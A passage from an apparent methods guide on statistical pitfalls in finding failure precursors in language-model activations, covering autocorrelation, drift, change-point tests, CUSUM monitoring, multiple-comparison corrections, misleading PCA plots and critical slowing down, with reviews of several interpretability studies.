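Some scores wander instead of returning to a fixed mean as AR(1) noise does. The standard model for this is a random walk, in which each score equals the previous one plus an independent random step. Random walks produce convincing shifts, because the typical difference in means between two equal halves is twice the standard deviation within each half. Someone who treated the scores as independent would therefore get a typical Z of √n. This false evidence gets stronger as the recording gets longer, with Z rising from 10 for 100 steps to 32 for 1,000.

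A steady trend causes the same problem. If a score rises in a straight line by 1.6 noise standard deviations over 100 steps, the means of its two halves differ by 0.8, as they do in run B. Many quantities, including context length, grow steadily during a run.

A long-memory series lies between AR(1) noise and a random walk. It has a fixed mean, but its autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Berkes and colleagues describe it with an exponent H between ½ and 1, where the autocovariance at lag j falls in proportion to j^(2H − 2). The standard error of the mean of n scores then falls in proportion to n^(H − 1) instead of n^(−½). With H = 0.9, recording 100 times as many scores reduces the standard error by only 37%, compared with 90% for independent scores. The series can stay above or below its mean for long stretches that look like shifts to a new level.

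Berkes and colleagues show that if a series has either a jump or long memory, a standard change-point statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer. Many tests for a jump therefore falsely detect one in a series with long memory, and most tests for long memory falsely detect it in a series with a jump. Autocorrelation plots also look much the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, Berkes and colleagues start from the statistic

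T = max over k of |S(k) − (k/n) S(n)| / (s √n),

where S(k) is the sum of the first k scores. (This is a version of the largest Z(k) that gives less weight to splits near the ends.) They cut the series where the maximum occurs and calculate T again on each piece. If the noise has short memory and there was one jump, both pieces should now look flat. If the series has long memory, the pieces will still wander. For long series, the larger of the two new values exceeds 1.48 only 5% of the time when the one-jump model is true.

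This order of testing is a drawback for someone who wants to establish a jump, because the one-jump model is the null hypothesis and the researcher keeps it unless the evidence against it is strong. In run B, each piece would have only about 50 scores, so the test could easily miss long memory. Passing it would therefore only weakly support a jump.

### Modelling drift and jumps together

A more direct approach is to estimate the drift, the noise and the jumps at the same time. In the model that Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, use, each observed score y(t) is the sum of a level μ(t) and noise ε(t):

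y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

μ(t) = μ(t − 1) + η(t) + δ(t)

ε(t) = φ ε(t − 1) + ν(t)

Here η(t) is a small random step that makes the level drift, ν(t) is fresh noise, and δ(t) is zero except at a jump. Their algorithm, DeCAFS (Detecting Changes in Autocorrelated and Fluctuating Signals), looks for the levels and jumps that fit the data best, with a fixed penalty β for each jump. It reports a jump after step t only if

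(μ(t + 1) − μ(t))² > β · Var(η),

that is, if the estimated level moves much further in one step than drift normally takes it.

To separate drift from noise, Romano and colleagues compare scores that are j steps apart. The variance of the difference is

j · Var(η) + 2 · Var(ν) · (1 − φʲ)/(1 − φ²).

The drift term keeps growing with j, while the noise term levels off. They estimate the variance at up to 15 distances and fit the parameters to the resulting curve. The estimates use medians, so a few jumps hardly affect them.

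In one example, Romano and colleagues use about 4,000 measurements from a probe moving down a borehole, where the readings should jump when the probe enters a new layer of rock. A standard method that assumes flat levels and independent noise found far too many jumps. Raising its penalty to allow for autocorrelation helped, but it still found too many. They consider the DeCAFS segmentation much more reasonable, although they judged it by eye and not against a record of the real layers.

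Drift can greatly reduce the test's power. Every additional score on either side of a jump makes the estimated levels more precise when there is no drift, but drift makes distant scores less useful for estimating the level near the jump, so a longer run eventually stops adding evidence. A jump of one noise standard deviation in the middle of a 100-step run with independent noise has an expected Z of 5.0 if the level is otherwise flat. If the level also drifts by 0.1 standard deviations per step, which typically adds up to one standard deviation over the run, the expected Z is at most about 2.2, however long the run lasts. A real jump of this size would usually go undetected, and no better method could recover it from a single series.

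DeCAFS also depends on its model being roughly right. Strong drift and high autocorrelation around a fixed mean produce similar data, so the algorithm can fit one as the other. In simulations by Romano and colleagues where the level followed a slow wave with no jumps, the model often fitted the wave as autocorrelated noise, which led to more false jumps. When autocorrelation is moderate, it may be enough to assume independent noise and raise the penalty, which worked surprisingly well in their simulations until φ exceeded about 0.5.

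### Comparing rival models

When it is unclear whether a series contains a trend, long memory or jumps, a researcher can fit a model of each kind and compare them. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2022), in *Changepoint Detection*, did this for the Central England temperature series, which has an annual average for each of the 362 years from 1659 to 2020. They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion,

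BIC = −2 log L + (number of parameters) · log n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. With 362 values, an extra parameter has to lower −2 log L by at least 5.9 to be worthwhile.

| Model | BIC |
|---|---|
| Seven changes of level, no trend, independent noise | 648.2 |
| Three changes of level and slope, independent noise | 650.7 |
| Connected line with one change of slope, independent noise | 654.2 |
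| Three changes of level and slope, AR(1) noise | 654.2 |
| One change of level, constant slope, AR(1) noise | 655.8 |
| Long memory | 655.9 |
| Long memory with an AR(1) term | 656.8 |

Shi and colleagues chose the model with three changes of level and slope, in 1700, 1739 and 1988. After allowing for those changes, they found a remaining autocorrelation of only 0.06. Much of the apparent autocorrelation in a series can therefore come from jumps that the model leaves out, and autocorrelation can also be mistaken for jumps.

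The model without a trend has the lowest BIC and fits the recent warming as separate jumps. It would be 3.6 times as probable as the model Shi and colleagues chose, by the formula they use to turn BIC scores into probabilities. They left it out of the main comparison because the series is known to contain a long-term trend. They also tested BIC on 500 simulated series with a weak trend like the one in the data since 1772. BIC picked the correct model, the one with a trend, in only 18% of them.

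If researchers test internal scores only for jumps, a score that rises slowly as the context grows will look like a series of steps, one of which may well fall shortly before the failure. The comparison should at least include a steady trend. Shi and colleagues could rely on independent knowledge that the climate has warmed, but a researcher usually knows much less about how a probe's score should behave.

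For a simple jump in 100 independent scores, BIC is about as strict as the test on the largest Z(k). The jump adds two parameters, its time and its size, so Z² must exceed 2 log 100, or 9.2, and Z must exceed 3.0. If both models also include a trend and autocorrelation, these can explain some of the same change as the jump, and in a short series the BIC values may be too close to choose between the explanations. Shi and colleagues point out that only long records allow a comparison with long memory.

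### Surrogate series and whitening

With surrogate series, a researcher can test for a jump without choosing a model of the noise. The researcher generates, say, 999 artificial series with the same autocorrelation as the real one and finds the largest Z(k) in each. If m of them match or exceed the real value, the p-value is (m + 1)/1,000. One common way to make the surrogates is to split the real series into sine waves, shift each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and add the waves back together. Shuffling the scores would not work, because it would destroy the autocorrelation.

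Surrogate tests lose power because a real jump also affects the surrogates. In a series that jumps halfway through, about 81% of the variance due to the jump is in a single slow wave. The surrogates keep this wave, so many of them also show a large difference between early and late scores. The recipe also assumes that the series has a fixed mean and that its end could join its beginning, so it is unsuitable for a random walk. An alternative is to fit a noise model to comparison runs and simulate the surrogates from it. A jump in the failing run then doesn't affect the surrogates, but the test again depends on a noise model.

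Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, remove the autocorrelation first, a step known as whitening. If each step's noise depends on the previous p steps with weights ρ₁, …, ρₚ, they calculate

y(t) = x(t) − ρ₁ x(t − 1) − … − ρₚ x(t − p).

The noise in y is independent, but whitening also changes the shape of the jump. The first whitened score after the jump contains all of it, but after p steps each score contains only the fraction 1 − (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ). With AR(1) noise and φ = 0.9, that fraction is one tenth. Fan and colleagues' test checks every possible time for this pattern of a spike followed by a small lasting shift. It runs online, updating as each new score arrives.

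The remaining power depends on how abrupt the jump is. For a jump of 2σ with 50 scores after it and a known mean before it, the expected Z would be 14 if the noise were independent. With φ = 0.9, the best possible test has an expected Z of 5.6, and most of that comes from the first score after the jump. If the same rise takes ten steps instead of one, the expected Z falls to about 3.6. A gradual internal change is therefore much harder to distinguish from autocorrelated noise than a sudden one, even when both end at the same level.

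The test needs good values for the weights, which Fan and colleagues estimate from a stretch of data without a change. They use simulation to set the threshold so that a chosen share of change-free series of a given length will raise an alarm. In their simulations with autocorrelated data, the test was more powerful than tests that assume independent noise. For an agent, the comparison runs could supply the change-free data, provided that the score behaves the same way in those runs as it does early in failing runs.

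### P-values at a change point found in the same data

Many researchers use an algorithm to find the change point and then run an ordinary t-test on the scores before and after it. The p-value is invalid because the algorithm picked the point where the difference was largest, and even in pure noise the scores will happen to look like a jump somewhere. This is why the critical value is 3.1, but the problem is easy to overlook when the search and the test are separate steps.

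The error is greatest when there is no real jump. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for quantities that an analyst had selected from the same data. When the analyst picked the largest of many values that were all noise, the interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With a strong signal, it contained the true value 89% of the time, because the analyst nearly always picked the value that really was the largest. A borderline jump therefore needs far more correction than an obvious one, which needs little.

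Conditional inference corrects the p-value by measuring how unusual the jump is among jumps that the algorithm would have reported. The method in *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) uses D, the difference between the mean of the h scores before the detected change point and the mean of the h scores after it. If there is no change nearby and the noise is independent, D is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2σ²/h. The method then takes these steps.

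1. Hold the rest of the data fixed and vary D.
2. Run the detection algorithm on each altered series, and note the values of D for which it finds the same change point.
3. Calculate the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, counting only those values.

As a simplified example, suppose the algorithm reports a change point only if the standardised difference exceeds 3.0. An observed value of 3.3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.00097. But noise alone exceeds 3.0 with probability 0.0027, so the p-value conditional on a report is 0.00097/0.0027, or 0.36. The conditional p-value falls to 0.05 at an observed value of about 3.8 and to 0.02 at 4.0.

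That is stricter than 3.1 because it offers a different guarantee. The 3.1 threshold limits how often a series without a jump produces any false finding, while the conditional p-value limits the error rate among the change points the algorithm reports. Neufeld and colleagues prefer the conditional guarantee. In one of their simulations, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the analyst had selected the wrong candidate.

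Conditional p-values tend to have low power, partly because they hold so much of the data fixed that little is left to compare. Carrington and Fearnhead fix only the scores outside the window and the average inside it. They simulate new scores within the window, calculate a conditional p-value for each simulated series and take a weighted average. The result is valid for any number of simulations as long as the real series is included in the average, and about ten simulations are enough to increase power noticeably. On genetic data, the method found more significant change points than an earlier version.

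Data splitting is simpler. The researcher finds the change point in one part of the data and tests it in another, where an ordinary p-value is valid. Testing on half of the scores divides the expected Z by √2, so a 4.0 would become about 2.8. This would still exceed 1.96, the correct critical value when the time is fixed in advance. Jia and colleagues instead apply their simulated threshold to every change point an algorithm reports. No selected value can exceed the largest one, so the threshold holds for any search method.

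These methods for a change in mean assume independent noise, and most versions also assume a known σ. Autocorrelation is a particular problem for splitting the data within a run. If a researcher finds the jump in the odd steps of run B and tests it on the even steps, the test is not independent, because at φ = 0.9 the even steps have nearly the same noise as the odd ones. Splitting by whole runs works better. The researcher can use some failing runs to find how many steps before the onset the score changes, then test for a change at that distance in the others.

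### Raising an alarm during the run

All of this looks back at a finished series. A monitor has to decide at each step whether the score has already changed, using only what it has recorded so far. The classic method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let p₀ be the distribution of scores before the change and p₁ the distribution after it. CUSUM starts at S(0) = 0 and then computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log [p₁(x(t)) / p₀(x(t))]).

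The CUSUM test keeps a running sum, S(t), and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. A score increases the sum if it is more likely after the change than before it, and reduces the sum if it is less likely. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long period before the change does not delay a later alarm.

For normal scores whose mean rises by one standard deviation, the logarithm is simply x − 0.5, with x measured in standard deviations above the old mean. With a threshold of 2.5, six invented scores would give an alarm at the sixth step:

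| Step | Score x | x − 0.5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

There is a limit to how quickly any such method can react. Let γ be the average number of steps between false alarms. A theorem by the statistician Gary Lorden says that for large γ and independent scores, the average delay after a change is at least about

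log γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one score from after the change increases the sum. CUSUM with the correct p₀ and p₁ approaches this limit.

For a rise of d standard deviations in a normal score, D = d²/2. In the invented example, allowing false alarms in 5% of 100-step runs means roughly one false alarm per 2,000 steps, and log 2,000 is 7.6. The jump of 0.8 standard deviations in run B gives D = 0.32, so even the best monitor would need about 7.6/0.32 = 24 steps on average to detect it. The first wrong action comes 5 steps after the jump. To give a warning within those 5 steps, the jump would have to be at least 1.7 standard deviations, or more if the noise is autocorrelated. A real change can therefore come before the failure and still be too small to act on in time.

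Itkin measured such delays for hallucinations, taking the onset to be the first token a human annotator had marked as hallucinated. The test data were 2,700 responses, 943 of them containing a hallucination. The detectors used 33 features per token, including text statistics and the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, but no activations. Itkin estimated a divergence of 3.5 per token, so if false alarms are 100 tokens apart on average, the shortest possible delay is (log 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

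The real detectors were much slower and missed most onsets:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Itkin says in the abstract that every detector catches less than a third of onsets, but the nonlinear per-token score catches at least a third. The delays of 11 to 13 tokens are short partly because they leave out the misses. When Itkin counts each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delays are 56 to 66 tokens.

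The allowed false-alarm rate was also high, at one per 100 tokens. A typical response had about 120 tokens, so a clean response would average more than one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean responses would require about 10,000 tokens between them, which would make the detectors even slower.

Accumulating evidence over time accounted for little of the recurrent network's advantage. Of the 19.3 tokens separating it from the linear score, 12.9 came from a better score for each token, 4.5 came from CUSUM, and the remaining 1.9 were within the margin of error. Itkin attributes much of the gap between the measured delay and the theoretical floor to reducing 33 features to a single number, which kept only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of divergence per token. At that rate, the expected delay would be 5.9 tokens. The rest of the gap arises because the formula assumes the scores are independent,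 but they are strongly autocorrelated.

Autocorrelation also makes the floor uncertain, because autocorrelated features carry less information than the estimate assumes. Hallucinated tokens also differed from faithful ones more in the spread of their features than in the means. The difference in means accounted for only 0.40 of the 3.5 units, so a test for a change in mean would have missed most of the difference.

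## Allowing for the search over layers, features and projections

A jump that passes the tests for drift and noise may still come before the failure only by chance, if the researcher found it by searching many series. In the invented example, the researcher picked one of 640 series because it jumped about 8 steps before the failure in 8 of 10 runs.

### How many hits to expect from chance

If none of the 640 series has anything to do with failure and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, about 32 will pass anyway. How surprising 8 out of 10 is depends on how often such a score jumps within a stretch of that length in any run. If the series are independent noise, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

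| How often a series jumps in any such stretch | Chance that a given series jumps in at least 8 of 10 runs | Chance that at least one of 640 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00004% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.008% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.16% | 64% |
| 40% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |

At a rate of 30%, the researcher should expect to find about one series as striking as the one they found.

The search is usually larger than the number of series. Suppose the researcher tried windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, three amounts of smoothing, and two ways of measuring distance between activations. That makes 18 versions of each series and 11,520 tests in total, and about 576 of them would pass by chance. The researcher may report only the version that worked. Even if they ran just one version, the alternatives matter if they would have chosen another when the plot looked different.

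The best-known warning comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. The sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews was compared with the model's activations at many combinations of layer and direction. Several combinations gave correlations with p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. These correlations were weak, and correcting for the number of tests would probably leave none of them significant.

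### The Bonferroni threshold

For 640 series, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.05/640, or 0.000078, which raises the critical value of a normal test statistic from 1.96 to 3.95. With all 18 versions of each series, the critical value rises to about 4.6.

This threshold limits the chance of any false finding to 5% no matter how the series are related, but it is too strict when they are similar. Each layer of a language model adds its output to what it received from the layer below, so neighbouring layers often give similar scores. If all 32 layers gave identical scores for each of the 20 directions, there would be only 20 different tests, and a critical value of 3.0 would be enough. The right value for the invented example is between 3.0 and 3.95.

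A looser alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among the series that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/640, and keeps the k smallest. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) applies the procedure across 416 brain regions. The procedure is a reasonable way to choose candidates for a further test, but some of them may well be false.

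### Shuffling labels and repeating the search

A permutation test can find the right threshold from the data. The researcher assigns the failure labels to runs at random, repeats the same search, and records the best result. Doing this a thousand times shows how good the best result would look by chance. A search by eye can't be repeated that often, so the researcher first has to turn it into a rule.

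The rule must also specify which steps to read in the 950 comparison runs, which have no onset. One option is to group each of the 50 failing runs with 19 comparison runs that lasted at least as long, and read all 20 over the ten steps before the failing run's onset. The test then has four stages.

1. For each of the 640 series, find the largest jump in each run's ten steps. Subtract the average for comparison runs from the average for failing runs, and divide by the standard error. Record only the largest of the 640 results.
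2. In each group of 20, pick one run at random and label it the failure. Every run keeps all of its scores.
3. Repeat the whole search with the new labels, including every window, smoothing and distance measure, and record the largest result again.
4. Do this B times. If m of the shuffled searches match or beat the real one, the p-value is (m + 1)/(B + 1).

Suppose the largest real statistic is 3.6 and 20 of 999 shuffled searches reach it. The p-value is then 21/1,000, or 0.021, although 3.6 would have failed the Bonferroni test. The shuffled searches keep each run's scores together, so they preserve both the similarity between layers and the autocorrelation within runs.

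Without dividing by the standard error, the noisiest series would produce the maximum in almost every shuffle and hide a smaller but clearer difference elsewhere. *GLOW* (2026), which presents a method for finding regions in images, deals with the same problem for regions of different sizes.

Testing the maximum also needs far fewer shuffles. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so to reach 0.05, a Bonferroni test on 640 series needs at least 12,799 shuffles, while a test of the maximum needs only 19. Using more makes the test more powerful. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random draws to test the effect of deleting directions from a model, so its p-values can't go below about 0.002. That is small enough to correct for eight main tests, but multiplying it by 640 would give a value above 1.

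In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) ran a search of this size on Mistral-7B, an open language model, comparing the model's internal distances between demographic groups with the distances between those groups' real survey answers. The search covered 1,089 locations, including 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in 5% of shuffles, depending on the type of group. The highest correlations with the real labels passed the test for all six types.

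A maximum that passes the test probably still overstates the effect, because the search favours locations where noise happened to raise the score. When Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

Researchers can also make the search smaller. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, tests one quantity fixed in advance and therefore needs no correction across layers. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) first looked for patterns in maps of layer against position for two models. They reduced these patterns to a single scoring formula, then applied it to six more models. The score separated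 correct from incorrect answers best in reasoning models on tasks that need several steps, although response length remained a competitive predictor.

### When shuffling is invalid

The shuffled searches are a fair comparison only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment of labels the shuffle can produce would have been equally likely if the scores were unrelated to failure. This condition can fail in several ways.

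A common mistake is to shuffle the labels without repeating the whole search. If the researcher used the failure labels to train a probe or choose a layer, they have to do so again after each shuffle. Otherwise only the real labels benefit from the search. GLOW's method builds its candidate regions from the data, so it rebuilds them in every permutation. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes judgments about evidence from a model's activations, also chooses its probe settings again each time.

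The shuffle also has to account for runs that share a task. Suppose the 1,000 invented runs were 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks. Attempts at the same task have similar activations, and hard tasks produce most of the failures. Shuffling labels across all the runs would break up these clusters and make the shuffled maxima too small. If some attempts at a task fail and others succeed, the researcher can shuffle labels within the task. If every attempt at a task has the same outcome, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole tasks, which leaves only 100 independent units. In a separate experiment, Robbani had 240 items for each type of group, but they came from only 12 pairs of groups. The test therefore flipped the sign of whole pairs, which allows 4,096 combinations.

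Shuffling labels may be valid but useless when there are very few units. Three failed training runs and three successful ones can be labelled in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, however many checkpoints each run contains.

A significant result also doesn't rule out a confounder, such as the length of the run or the words in it. In the Dead Salmons experiments, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the network. Apparently, the words alone were enough for the probes on the random networks to predict sentiment.

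### Why two-dimensional plots of activations mislead

Some searches end with a plot instead of a test. The researcher reduces the activations from a run to two dimensions, joins the points in order and sees the path turn shortly before the failure. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on.

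A turn in such a plot can appear without any change in the process that produced the data. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed this for a random walk in many dimensions. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk is then nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. This fixes the shape of the walk, so PCA finds almost the same curves every time. Over n steps, the position along component k follows

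(1/k) · cos(πkt/n),

apart from its overall size and sign. The variance along component k is proportional to

λ(k) = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]),

which is close to n²/(π²k²) for a long walk and small k. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the share of the variance is

6/(π²k²).

| Component | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
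| 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |

A plot that captures three quarters of the variance in two dimensions may therefore look like evidence of a simple structure even when the data are only a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the predicted curves very closely.

The first component is half a cosine wave. It starts almost flat, changes fastest in the middle and levels off again, with half of its movement in the middle third of the run. Plotted against time, this looks like a transition between two states. The second component goes out and comes back. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting it against the first gives a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. (Plots of one cosine against another are called Lissajous curves.)

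In a hypothetical run of 100 steps that starts to fail at step 58, the turn would come at step 50, 8 steps before the failure. But any random walk of 100 steps would turn there too, whether or not a failure followed. One simple check is to drop the last 20 steps and repeat the PCA. The turn of a random walk moves to step 40, the new midpoint, while a real change at step 50 should stay roughly where it was.

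A researcher can compare the real plot with plots of random walks that have the same number of steps and the same overall drift. To make each walk, they can take the differences between successive activations, shuffle their order and add them up again from the same starting point. This keeps the size of every step and both ends of the path. Each shuffled path needs its own PCA, because the real path's components would not suit it. If the real plot doesn't stand out among, say, 20 shuffled ones, its turn is not evidence of a transition.

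This comparison is suitable only if the activations drift without returning to a fixed mean. If they do keep returning to one, the shuffled paths will travel too far, and the researcher should instead simulate AR(1) noise with the same autocorrelation φ. Such a process starts to depart from a random walk after about 1/(1 − φ²) steps, according to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula. That is about 5 steps for φ = 0.9 and 50 for φ = 0.99, so a run of 100 steps can resemble a random walk if its autocorrelation is very high.

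Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also applied PCA to the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training. The paths looked almost identical to those of random walks, except that they had more variance along the first component, as a steady drift would produce. These plots are poor at showing how training differs from a random walk, so the resemblance doesn't mean that training is random.

### A "phase transition" across layers

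In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system when a quantity such as temperature passes a critical value. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to hallucinations, in which a model states something false, and describes factual errors as a sudden move from a stable state to a high-energy one while the model generates its answer.

The study tested Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 42 layers, on 900 hallucinated and 900 factual answers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few features from a large set, provided 131,072 features at each layer. The "energy" of an answer is the squared distance between its features and the average for factual answers. The gap in energy between hallucinated and factual answers was close to zero up to layer 22. It then rose from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35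 and levelled off.

That is a change across layers, not over time. The model passes each token through all 42 layers before it produces the next one. Layer 35 therefore comes after layer 23 in the calculation for a single token, but neither is earlier in the answer. A change over time would appear at one layer as the score moved from token to token. The answers are too short to show much change of this kind, averaging 4.9 tokens in the main dataset and 1.5 words in the second.

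The rise is also less abrupt than the term suggests. A 20.7-fold increase over 12 layers averages about 29% per layer. Some of the increase may come from the scale of the features, because the gap is a squared distance. If the features became 4.5 times as large between the two layers, the gap would grow just as much even if the relative difference stayed constant. Dividing each layer's gap by the typical spread of factual answers at that layer would test this.

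Chen and colleagues start the transition zone at the first layer with three increases in a row and end it where the gap is largest. This rule locates a zone but doesn't test whether one exists. If the 41 changes between neighbouring layers were increases or decreases at random, three increases in a row would still occur somewhere 96% of the time. Resampling the answers 1,000 times put the start at or very near layer 23, so the boundary is stable within this dataset. But the resampling drew on all 1,800 answers, including those in the test set.

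The study does provide good evidence that the model's internal state differs between hallucinated and factual answers. A probe on 100 features from layers 23 to 35 had an AUROC of 0.93 on the main dataset and 0.80 on the second, which was not used to train it. Features from all 42 layers did almost as well, at 0.91 and 0.79. Even layers 0 to 12 gave 0.81 and 0.73, although the energy gap there was close to zero. Much of the information was therefore available in layers well before the supposed transition.

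### Curvature and variance slope in long conversations

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, do follow a model over time. They take one activation per turn of a conversation, h(t), at the end of the user's message and before the model acts. With v(t) = h(t) − h(t − 1), they compute two statistics:

- temporal curvature, the cosine of the angle between v(t) and v(t − 1), which is 1 if the activation keeps moving in the same direction and −1 if it reverses;
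- variance slope, the slope of a straight line through the total variance of the activations up to each turn, which is positive if they spread out as the conversation goes on.

The study compared correct and incorrect conversations in six pairings of task and model, using one fixed layer per model. The tasks were mathematics, coding, and simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Incorrect conversations had lower average curvature than correct ones in all six pairings, by 0.030 to 0.148, and also lower variance slopes. The difference in variance slope was significant in four pairings but not in the two airline ones (p = 0.30 and 0.057).

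This first comparison involved only 12 tests, and the consistent direction suggests that the differences are not just noise. Liang and colleagues' interpretation of negative curvature as a reversal of direction is weaker, because ordinary noise around a fixed mean also produces negative curvature. For AR(1) noise in many dimensions, the expected cosine is −(1 − φ)/2, which is −0.5 for independent noise and 0 for a random walk. Slightly lower curvature in failed conversations could therefore mean only that successive activations were less alike. The comparison also uses each conversation's average, which can include turns after the first mistake, so it doesn't show that the difference came before the failure.

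Liang and colleagues then widened the search by dividing the customer-service conversations into sequences of three actions, such as reading a record twice and then replying. They tested the 20 most common sequences in each of two domains with both statistics, making 80 comparisons in all. The main text describes no correction for multiple comparisons. They singled out four sequences in the shop domain and six in the airline domain as informative. Two sequences appear on both lists, but lists of that length chosen at random would share at least two about a third of the time.

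Finally, they used the statistics to decide when the model should reason at length before acting. The headline result is an increase in task success from 24.1% to 39.6%. These are the averages over two domains and two models:

| When the model reasons at length | Task success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Every turn | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then when variance slope is high | 38.1% |
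| First two turns, then when curvature is low | 39.4% |
| The better of the last two in each setting | 39.6% |

More than two thirds of the gain comes from reasoning on the first two turns, before either statistic can trigger anything. The headline figure also uses the better statistic in each setting, chosen after the results were known. The curvature thresholds differ between settings, from −0.10 to −0.20, and the main text doesn't mention separate tasks for choosing them. On the shop tasks with the smaller model, thresholds of −0.15, −0.20 and −0.25 gave success rates of 38.8%, 39.7% and 36.3%, so the choice of threshold can change the result by about 3 points.

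The variance-slope trigger is especially hard to explain as a warning of failure, because it fires when the slope is high and failed conversations had lower slopes than successful ones. It may help simply by adding more reasoning after the second turn. The comparison did not include a policy that reasoned equally often but at random turns, which would test that explanation.

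## Choosing the failures and the runs to compare them with

The jump in the invented example is still based on 10 memorable failures, no matter how carefully the researcher corrects for noise and for the search. Looking only at failures can make a precursor appear where there is none. Ecologists know this problem well because they often have to study the collapse of lakes, reefs and fisheries from historical records. They also have a theory of what a real precursor should look like.

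### Critical slowing down

A stable system recovers from small disturbances. If conditions gradually worsen, it may recover more and more slowly until it reaches a bifurcation, where the stable state disappears and the system moves abruptly to a different one. Scientists call this slowing recovery critical slowing down.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, start from a simple model in which a control parameter λ rises slowly towards 0:

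dX = −(X² + λ) dt + σ dW

Here W is random noise and σ its strength. While λ is negative, X has a stable state at √|λ| and returns to it at a rate of 2√|λ|. At λ = 0 the stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish, which is known as a saddle-node bifurcation. If λ changes slowly enough, the variance of X and its autocorrelation at a distance of Δ are approximately

Var(X) = σ² / (4√|λ|)

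ρ(Δ) = e^(−2√|λ|Δ).

Both rise because slower recovery leaves more of each disturbance in place when the next one arrives. With σ = 1 and Δ = 1, the formulas give:

| Distance from the bifurcation, \|λ\| | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

The signal comes late, because the variance doubles only after the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the bifurcation. It comes even later if the measurement mixes X with steady fluctuations unrelated to the bifurcation. If an alarm goes off when the measured variance is 50% above its starting level, it does so 56% of the way to the bifurcation for X alone, but 98% of the way if the unrelated fluctuations begin with ten times the variance of X. A probe reads one direction out of thousands, so it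 could easily have this problem. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes ecological models in which the most common warning signals do not appear before a collapse, also because of the directions in which the system moves.

Some abrupt transitions involve no slowing down at all. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, describe three cases in which the theory predicts no useful trend:

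- A large outside shock, such as a sudden surge in fishing, pushes the system out of its stable state.
- Random fluctuations happen to carry the system over the boundary, although the stable state is as strong as ever.
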